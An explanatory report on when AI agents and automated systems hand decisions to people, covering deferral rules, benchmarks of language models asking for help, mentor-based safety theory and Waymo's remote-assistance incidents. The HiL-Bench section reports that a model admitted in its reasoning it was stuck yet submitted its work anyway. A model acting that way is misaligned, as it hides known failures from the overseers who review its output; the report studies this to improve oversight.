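Chow's rule treats the first two alike because the agent is equally likely to be right about them. A system that has learned to defer would ask only about the second, but it needs enough past examples to estimate the accuracies in both columns, and it has few or none for a new kind of invoice. Learning to defer therefore works best for recurring difficulties, not the new ones that exception triggers are meant for.

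### Robots that ask which bowl

Robots provided an early test of a formal rule for asking. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, described KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works in four steps:

1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
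2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person.

The researchers set the cut-off by conformal prediction, using 400 scenarios with known answers. The user chooses a target success rate instead of weighing errors against questions. With a target of 85%, the right option must pass the cut-off in at least 85% of new scenarios. In the rest, the robot may confidently do the wrong thing. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

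The guarantee holds only if the person chooses correctly and the new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400, so it doesn't cover the unfamiliar cases that an exception trigger is meant for. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average across scenarios. A robot could meet its 85% target and still fail every time it encountered one rare kind of object.

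Later work addressed both limits. *INSIGHT* (2025) tested ways of deciding when a robot needs help, first on data like its training data and then with moved or unseen objects, where the conformal guarantee no longer formally applies. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) addressed one reason robots ask for help too often. If an overconfident model often gives the right option a very low probability, the cut-off has to be so low that many wrong options also pass, and the robot keeps asking. The proposed method reduced these requests by making the model consider what the user might intend and give real weight to "none of these".

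### How far language models depart from the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models sensibly weigh making an error against asking a question. They gave eight models yes-or-no decisions from records of real human choices, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, a lender approved a loan, or readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a check.

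Each model first made a prediction. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. The prompt usually included a statistic about how reliable the prediction was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying this figure, the researchers could estimate each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it passed on half of its decisions. Each threshold would be right for one ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a question, which follows from Chow's rule:

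| Model | Threshold | Cost ratio it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, by the researchers' estimate, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were certain to be right. The prompts in this part of the study didn't mention costs, so no single threshold was correct, but the results do show that a company can't rely on a model's default. Model size didn't predict how readily a model asked for help. The larger Qwen model asked more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini asked less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

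With a cost ratio of 200, the invoice agent needs a threshold of 99.5%. If it used GPT-5-nano's threshold, it would pay an invoice when it had a 95% chance of being right, at an expected loss of €100. Mixtral's threshold would make it ask about most of the invoices it could handle without help.

The researchers also left out the statistic and used how often a model asked for help to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its accuracy. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on Wikipedia comments. These estimates are indirect, and somewhat unreliable for models whose requests for help didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

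Next, the researchers told two of the models that an error cost four times as much as a question, which makes the right threshold 75%. They counted how often each model made the right choice between acting and asking:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

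Qwen improved only when it was both given the cost ratio and allowed to reason about it. Even then, it made the wrong choice about a fifth of the time, although the prompt contained every number it needed.

Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. For example, with an accuracy of 91% and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, which is below 1, so the model should act. The training covered hotels, loans and Wikipedia comments, with cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made the right choice in at least 98.3% of cases on every task and wording, and in 100% of cases on films, which weren't part of its training.

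When the researchers removed the statistic, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its guesses were too optimistic. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it to apply Chow's rule, even in a new domain, but not to estimate *p*, which an agent handling an unfamiliar invoice would have to do because no such statistic comes with the invoice.

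### Noticing that something is missing

In that study, the prompt asked the model after every prediction whether to act or escalate, but an agent at work has to notice for itself that it needs help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 300 programming and database tasks from which people had removed or obscured essential facts. One database task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Each task had three to five such gaps, and most became visible only after the agent had started work. The agent could question a language model that played the part of a person and supplied a missing fact only if the question was about it.

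| Model | Gaps resolved, database | Gaps resolved, programming | Relevant questions, database | Relevant questions, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 23.5% | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 27.0% | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 36.2% | 35.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 34.6% | 54.3% | 26.3% |

The models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for missing facts. This drop overstates the problem, because the researchers chose tasks that a model could pass only by filling every gap. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, but was still below two thirds for every model in both fields. These models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

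In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Software outside the model could check for such admissions and alert a person. Like an external approval gate, it wouldn't rely on the agent to stop itself.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding it with 0.3 points for each relevant question and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. After training, the model found more gaps and asked better questions. Training on database tasks also improved its results on programming tasks, and vice versa. This is more encouraging than the result for Chow's rule because the model had to detect the gaps itself. But the same team had planted the gaps in both kinds of task, so the transfer may not extend to gaps that arise naturally.

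### Asking a stronger model

Some agents ask a stronger model for help instead of a person. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) gave a small model text-based household tasks and handed a step to a large model whenever the small model's uncertainty passed a threshold. Handing over about 15% of the steps was enough to match the large model's results. The small model Qwen3-80B succeeded in 68.3% of tasks alone and 80.8% with help from GPT-5.2, which succeeded in 78.3% alone.

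Handing over about as many steps at random achieved 77.0%, so most of the gain came from having a better model do some of the work, and chance could explain the rest. The uncertainty score was only moderately good at identifying bad steps. Its AUROC was 71% when measured on the chosen action and 60% when measured on the reasoning before it.

Shaikh's version lets the small model hand over partway through an answer. The threshold then also depends on how much work remains, and waiting can help because the next step may settle the doubt. The invoice agent has a similar choice, since looking up the order may take less effort than asking a clerk. Shaikh also proved a limit on how much a poorly calibrated estimate can worsen the outcome, and concluded that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule for handing over. In a first test with two small programming models, two of his three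 predictions held.

These results don't apply directly to human help. A large model can answer at any hour and doesn't tire, so its *q* stays roughly constant however many questions it gets. A human reviewer's *q* may fall as approval fatigue sets in. Chow's rule leaves out this effect because it treats every question separately.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

Chow's rule compares average costs, which suits a company that makes thousands of payments and can absorb a few €2,000 errors. It is less suitable when one error would be irreparable, partly because the system can't learn to avoid such an error by making it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't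 tell which is which without trying one. It needs help from someone who knows, called a mentor in this research.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised, pessimistic agent that can defer to a mentor. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world based on what it has observed. It selects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a threshold *β*, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It lets the mentor choose the action instead if the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst-case result, or if every plan might earn nothing.

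This makes the agent wary of anything that has never happened before. Let *E* be such an event, for example the deletion of all supplier records. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until *E* happens, after which all rewards are zero. No observation can count against this model before *E* occurs, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in mind and avoids *E*. The guarantee is

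$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here *w*(*μ*) is the probability the agent initially assigned to the true model, and *c*<sub>E</sub> compares the initial probability of the model that punishes *E* with that of the true model. If the product of *w*(*μ*) and *c*<sub>E</sub> is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires *β* to be 99.999999%.

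The designers don't have to describe *E* or know that it is dangerous. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. But the possibilities that the agent considers must include both the true world and the mentor's way of acting. The mentor needn't be perfect, though the designers must trust the mentor not to cause *E*. The agent also tends to avoid harmless novelties, such as a company's first payment to Iceland, until the mentor has made one. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level, and the calculations are feasible only with very simple models.

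Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the models of the world with a measure of similarity. They wanted a low total risk of catastrophe across all of the agent's decisions, which is a demanding aim. An agent that is 99.9% safe each time has only a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 decisions. Their guarantee has four premises:

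1. A mentor is available at every step and shows the agent what to do, following a fixed policy.
2. An action that the mentor chose in one case is almost as safe in a similar case.
3. The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn.
4. The agent can measure how far a new case is from those it has asked about.

The first premise allows the mentor to make mistakes, because the guarantee is only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. The second has an exact form:

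$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

In this formula, *μ*(*x*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action *a* in case *x*, and *π*(*x*) is what the mentor would do in that case. The extra risk of copying the mentor's action from another case *x*′ is at most a constant *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′.

Without the third premise, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible cases into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find it in another. If the agent asks too rarely, it has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough decisions these risks add up to a near-certain catastrophe.

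When all four premises hold, a simple method works. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the nearest earlier case in which it asked and the mentor chose that action. If that case is too far away, the agent asks, does what the mentor does and remembers the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also sometimes asks at random, to keep learning. The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. As the planned number of decisions grows, both the agent's total extra risk and the share of decisions on which it asks approach zero.

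The 2025 paper extended the result to agents whose actions change the situations they meet later and who must also earn rewards. It also reduced the number of questions. For *T* decisions about cases described by *n* features, this number grows in proportion to at most

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

If we ignore the constants, the agent would ask for help in about 3% of a million decisions when one feature describes each case, 53% with ten features and 93% with a hundred. With ten features, it would need to make 10²² decisions before the share fell to 10%. The constants could change these figures a good deal, but an invoice has far more than ten features that might matter. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of questions is "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, but they expect that giving the agent data from earlier cases would reduce it considerably.

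### Whether the assumptions hold where help is needed

The second and fourth premises are most doubtful when a mistake would do the most harm. For example, a forged invoice may look nearly identical to a genuine one, differing by a few digits of the account number.

Plaut and colleagues answer a similar objection with an example from medicine. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry much the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the cases would place them far apart. The agent only needs to know how far away the nearest earlier case is, and doesn't have to construct that description itself.

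The theorem still holds under this reply, but the difficulty is now in defining distance. The researchers concede that their method needs something like a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. A designer who knows that account numbers matter can define the distance to be large whenever one changes. But that designer could just as well write an approval gate for such changes, and the theory was meant to help with dangers that nobody had foreseen.

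The first premise is also stronger than it looks. The mentor in these proofs decides what to do, whereas a reviewer usually approves or refuses what the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might not recognise that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if the same mentor would never take those actions. For example, a clerk who would never think of sending a supplier's payment to a new foreign account may still approve the transfer if the agent proposes it. The guarantees therefore fit a system that has the clerk choose the account better than one that has the clerk approve the agent's choice.

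## What happens between the call for help and the answer

Exception-triggered intervention works only if, once the trigger fires, the system can wait safely and a person is available who will give a better answer than the system would have.

### The hardest cases with the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the operator may answer a call for help badly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, along with the job of taking over when the automation fails. The machine handles the easy cases, so the operator gets the hardest ones with the least practice.

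Operators also need time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time. A good automatic controller can make this worse by compensating for a slow fault until it no longer can, so the operator takes over late and without warning. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. For example, a clerk who once processed fifty invoices a day and now sees three strange ones a week will gradually forget what suppliers normally charge.

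The loss of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 is an example of a failed handover. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigators, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured the Airbus A330's speed as it cruised over the Atlantic. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, so control passed to two co-pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never identified the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

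The autopilot detected the contradictory readings and alerted the crew at once, as an exception trigger should. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute. But neither co-pilot had high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings, and the autopilot didn't keep flying while they worked out what had happened. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so although the accident shows how a correct call for help can fail, it can't tell us how often this happens.

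### How long a driver needs

Carmakers can give the person some time by having the system keep driving after it calls. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, sets the terms for cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The handover has three stages:

1. The system demands that the driver take over, and keeps driving.
2. If the driver doesn't respond, it makes the demand more insistent within 4 seconds, for example by vibrating the seat.
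3. If the driver still hasn't responded after at least 10 seconds, it begins a fallback manoeuvre, in which the car normally brakes to a standstill at no more than 4 metres per second squared, with its hazard lights on.

After a severe failure, the car may begin the fallback manoeuvre immediately. If the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must make the demand early enough for the car to stop before getting there.

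The regulation originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds and another 160 metres while it brakes. If the system first detects an obstacle 200 metres ahead, the car will reach it in 5.5 seconds. The system therefore has to deal with sudden dangers itself, and the handover is useful mainly for problems it can predict. The regulation also requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand over, which no detector of unfamiliar inputs can guarantee.

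Most drivers can take over from an automated car within ten seconds. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, in which drivers took about 3 seconds on average. They responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or similar device. But in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency.

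Drivers also need time to start driving well after they take the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to Manual*, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. A designer who treats the handover as complete when the driver touches the wheel will therefore underestimate how long the danger lasts.

### The San Francisco blackout

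A robotaxi has no driver, so it sends requests for help to remote staff. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described this arrangement in *Advice, not control* (2026). Its remote agents answer specific requests, and the car's software can accept or reject their advice. The agents don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

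On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing with the state's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said it had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But the cars sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to cross, and they waited until someone answered.

Waymo's cars met dark traffic signals from about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or recalling them to the depot.

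Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which is at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Those stops add up to at least 53 hours. After over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, fewer than 64 cases. Waymo knows of two cars that police, firefighters or other emergency workers moved by hand.

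The total overstates the effect of the dark signals, because some cars had stopped for other reasons, such as heavy traffic or another stationary vehicle. Waymo also argues that nobody can be sure every car really needed help without reviewing each stop. But the 96% figure is a poor measure of the disruption the stops caused, because a car that blocks an intersection for fifteen minutes and then drives on counts as a success.

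Most of the cars' requests for confirmation may have been unnecessary. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. A check that is little burden when a company has a few dozen cars can therefore become a heavy one when it has hundreds in one city, even if neither the software nor the signals have changed.

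### Why requests arrive together

Companies can staff a help desk cheaply when requests are independent, because cars tend to need help at different times. A blackout removes this advantage by giving every car in the area the same problem at once, and cars with the same software respond in the same way.

Suppose a company has 600 cars in a city and ten agents, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car asks for help once per hour of driving, so about ten requests arrive each minute and five agents are busy. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in about one minute out of 600, and the agents will soon catch up.

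Then the power fails, and each car asks once every ten minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, 60 requests would arrive each minute, three times as many as the agents can answer. But a waiting car sends no new request, so the queue doesn't grow forever. It settles when the cars still driving produce exactly as many requests as the agents can answer. If *N* is the number of cars, *c* the number of agents, *T* the driving time between requests and *s* the time per answer, the number of cars standing still is approximately

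$$N - \frac{cT}{s} = 600 - \frac{10 \times 10}{0.5} = 400$$

Two thirds of the fleet is then stopped, and each car waits about 20 minutes for its answer. The queue grows quickly, with about 250 cars stopped after the first ten minutes.

| | Ordinary evening | Blackout | Blackout with three quarters fewer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time between requests | 60 min | 10 min | 40 min |
| Requests per minute if no car had to wait | 10 | 60 | 15 |
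| Requests the agents can answer per minute | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cars standing still once the queue settles | About 5 | 400 | About 8 |

A manager can also be misled because cars that are already waiting send no new requests. Once the queue has settled, the agents receive only 20 requests a minute, twice the usual number, while 400 cars block the streets. The number of cars waiting and the time they have waited are better warnings than the number of new requests, unless the manager catches the surge in the first few minutes.

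To keep up with the blackout, the company would need at least 30 agents. On ordinary evenings, 25 of them would have nothing to do and would get little practice, which was Bainbridge's worry. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper, and it is one of two fixes that Waymo reported. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests about dead signals. It has also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in these requests, so that staff can act sooner.

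The order in which agents answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a boxed-in car before the Waymo blocking it. Smith had seen other companies in the industry sort and assign requests poorly when there were more than staff could handle, and he warned that this can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He first offered this as speculation about the blackout, and also suggested that the cars might have lost wireless contact or rejected the agents' advice. Waymo later described a backlog, which is consistent with there being too many requests, but it didn't say how it ordered them.

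Nobody outside the companies can repeat the calculation with real figures. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report is by Markey's staff, not a Senate committee, and he is a critic of the industry who wants stricter laws. The missing figures still matter, because 70 agents could be plenty for 3,000 cars if each car requests help once a day, but far too few if each requests it every ten minutes.

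### The right question and the wrong answer

Even a prompt answer can be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport safety board, sets out what followed:

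1. The car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

Nobody was hurt. The trigger had worked as it should. The car detected that it might be facing a school bus, stopped in a safe place and sent the right question to a person. Waiting there until the bus moved off would have delayed the car by perhaps a minute, but the person's answer led it to commit a violation instead.

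The NTSB hasn't determined why the agent answered "No". Markey's staff asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The licence concern applies mainly to Waymo's overseas agents, who hold local licences, but this agent was in Michigan. Delay by itself is also an unlikely explanation. Waymo's median one-way delay to its US centres is about 150 milliseconds, and the bus had its stop arms out before the car sent its question and after it received the answer. Such delays matter more for remote driving, which Tesla told Markey its staff can do at up to 10 miles per hour. When a stationary car requests help, queueing time and the quality of the answer matter far more.

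All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This protection is weakest when the car most needs help, because it then can't check the advice reliably. A car can reject advice to drive into a wall because it can detect the wall itself, but if it asks about a bus's signals because it isn't sure of them, it has little basis for overruling the reply. A better safeguard is to require more confirmation for the answer that lets the car move. "Yes" could keep the car where it is immediately, while "No" could take effect only if a second agent agrees or the car sees that the stop arms are folded away.

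The Austin case also isn't representative of all Waymo's school bus violations. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo traced earlier violations to its software. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus drove on to make room because the software determined that they might be in its way. Waymo corrected this by mid-November 2025, two months before the Austin agent answered "No". Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the correction, and that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into why. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Preventing both kinds of violation requires better software as well as better-trained agents, because an agent can give a wrong answer and a car can drive on without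 requesting help.

### When the car doesn't ask

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, saying they had repeatedly entered active construction zones where people were working (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). On 5 November, three of the cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles on Interstate 280. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

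The remedy depends on whether the cars failed to recognise these situations or asked for help and got none. The clearest evidence comes from similar events in the spring. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars didn't recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

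The recall report mentions no request for help before a car entered a closure. It mentions remote assistance only in the remedy, which lets agents do more to help once a car is inside a construction zone. The updated software was also meant to recognise such zones better and slow the car when it might be in one. In these cases the failure apparently came before any call, and more agents would not have kept the cars out.

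Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, so the November incidents happened after the fix, as the DMV pointed out. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary on the car website AutoSpies of a recall Waymo filed on 19 November, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. The public statements by the DMV and Waymo don't make clear whether any of these cars asked for help. The cars more likely failed to recognise the closures, an inference from the spring recall and the DMV's demand that Waymo prove its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

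The incident on Interstate 280 happened during a "traffic break", in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic, in this case while officers cleared debris. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. On Interstate 280, the Waymo tried to go around. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers had to block it with their vehicles and that the Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident. The police car, flashing lights, slow traffic and gap were each ordinary, so a detector that scores objects separately might find nothing unusual in the scene.

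A second recall, filed on the same day, concerned intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo crashed after following an officer's directions and then losing sight of the officer. AutoSpies reports that the crash happened on 8 May 2026, after the car had stopped at the officer's signal. Passing traffic blocked the car's view, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car recognised the situation correctly at first but went wrong once the officer was hidden, because an intersection with no officer in sight looks familiar. A trigger based only on what the car sees at each moment would miss this. The car needs a rule that an order to stop remains in force until someone lifts it or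 a remote agent has checked.

### When stopping is dangerous

Systems usually stop as a fallback while they wait for help, because a stationary system seems unable to do any more harm. That is nearly true when the system is processing an invoice, but the safety of stopping a vehicle depends on where it stops. TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways* describes an empty Waymo that got stuck on railway tracks in San Diego and reversed through the crossing barrier to avoid a train. If it had stayed still until an agent answered, the train could have hit it.

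On flooded roads, the opposite danger is that a car keeps moving when it should stop. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. A better detector wouldn't help in this case, because the car has already detected the hazard but uses the wrong fallback. Even the fallback manoeuvre in UN Regulation No. 157 may leave a car stopped in a motorway lane, though later amendments let the system change lanes during the manoeuvre.

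A minimal risk condition is the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue. Smith has argued for four years that the industry standard should set a minimum for what qualifies. He would not include pausing in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't pause. In his view, a system that does this while it waits for remote help arguably shouldn't qualify as "Level 4", the class of automation that must reach a safe stop without a person.

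Several companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles usually pull over if they can't reach a remote agent in time. As Markey's staff point out, this assumes that the car can find a safe place and get there without remote help. A car that can't interpret a construction zone may be able to do so, but one boxed in by other robotaxis at a dark intersection can't.

The cost of waiting also changes when a system should ask. Let *h* be the harm done by each minute of waiting and *w* the expected wait in minutes. With *p* as the chance that the system is right and *q* as the chance that the person is, the rule from the previous section becomes: ask when

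$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{error}} > c_{\text{ask}} + (1-q)\,c_{\text{error}} + h\,w$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrong decision at a dark signal costs €100,000 on average, and that the car is right 99.9% of the time and the agent 99.99%. Suppose also that asking the agent costs €1, and that each minute in the intersection costs €10 in delay and risk to others. Crossing without help then has an expected cost of €100. Asking has an expected cost of €16 if the answer takes half a minute, but €211 if it takes 20 minutes, as in the blackout example. The car should ask if it expects an answer within about nine minutes, and otherwise treat the signal as a four-way stop and cross.

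A car could follow this rule if the help desk told it the length of the queue. The danger is that it would then make the most decisions alone during an emergency, when its accuracy on ordinary days is least likely to apply. If the blackout lowered its accuracy from 99.9% to 99.7%, crossing would cost €300 and even a 20-minute wait would be worthwhile. Similarly, Waymo's blackout marker may help the cars judge dark intersections better, or it may only make them ask for help less often. The number of requests would fall in both cases.

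A car is safer if it asks for help before it reaches a place where it can't wait. At 50 km/h, it covers about 140 metres in 10 seconds, so if it asks that far before an intersection, the answer can often arrive on the way. If no answer comes, the car can pull over before the intersection. Human drivers follow a similar rule at railway crossings, where they don't enter until there is room on the other side.

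Software agents can also reach points where it isn't safe to stop and wait. An agent that moves a company's supplier records to a new system can safely wait before it starts or after it finishes. But if it switches off the old system and then stops for help with a strange record on Friday evening, nobody can pay a supplier until someone answers on Monday. The designer can have the agent check all the records before it switches anything off, or keep the old system running until the move is complete, so that the agent always has a state it can safely return to.

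## Choosing and combining the two

The invoice agent's gates hold payments above €10,000 and changes to bank details, and its trigger calls a clerk about unfamiliar invoices. Four invented cases show where the two overlap and where neither helps:

| Invoice | Approval gate | Exception trigger |
|---|---|---|
| €3,800 from a regular supplier, in the usual layout, with a new account number | Holds it | Lets it through |
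| €600 for translating a patent, a service the company has never bought | Lets it through | Calls a clerk |
| €48,000 for a used crane, handwritten, from an unknown seller | Holds it | Calls a clerk |
| Thirty ordinary invoices for €280, each sent twice | Lets them through | Lets them through |

In the first case, a fraudster may have copied a real invoice and changed only the account number. The gate works no matter how closely the rest of the invoice matches the original. It also gives the reviewer a specific task, phoning the supplier on the number already in the company's records. When the trigger flags the invoice for the patent translation, the clerk learns only that the invoice is unusual and has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with it.

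The crane meets both conditions, but this adds less protection than it seems to, because one person still decides. If that person catches 70% of bad requests, having a second reason to ask them doesn't by itself raise that percentage. The software should at least send one request that gives both reasons. A manager who sees only "payment above €10,000" may consider whether the company can afford a crane but not whether the seller exists.

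The duplicates cost the company €8,400. Software can find them by comparing order numbers with those already paid, if someone thought of duplicates beforehand. The €10,000 limit on a supplier's 30-day total needs less foresight, but it doesn't stop a payment until the 36th of the 60, after the company has paid about 17 duplicates. An audit at the end of the month can find those 17, and an honest supplier will refund them.

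### Delay, workload and blame

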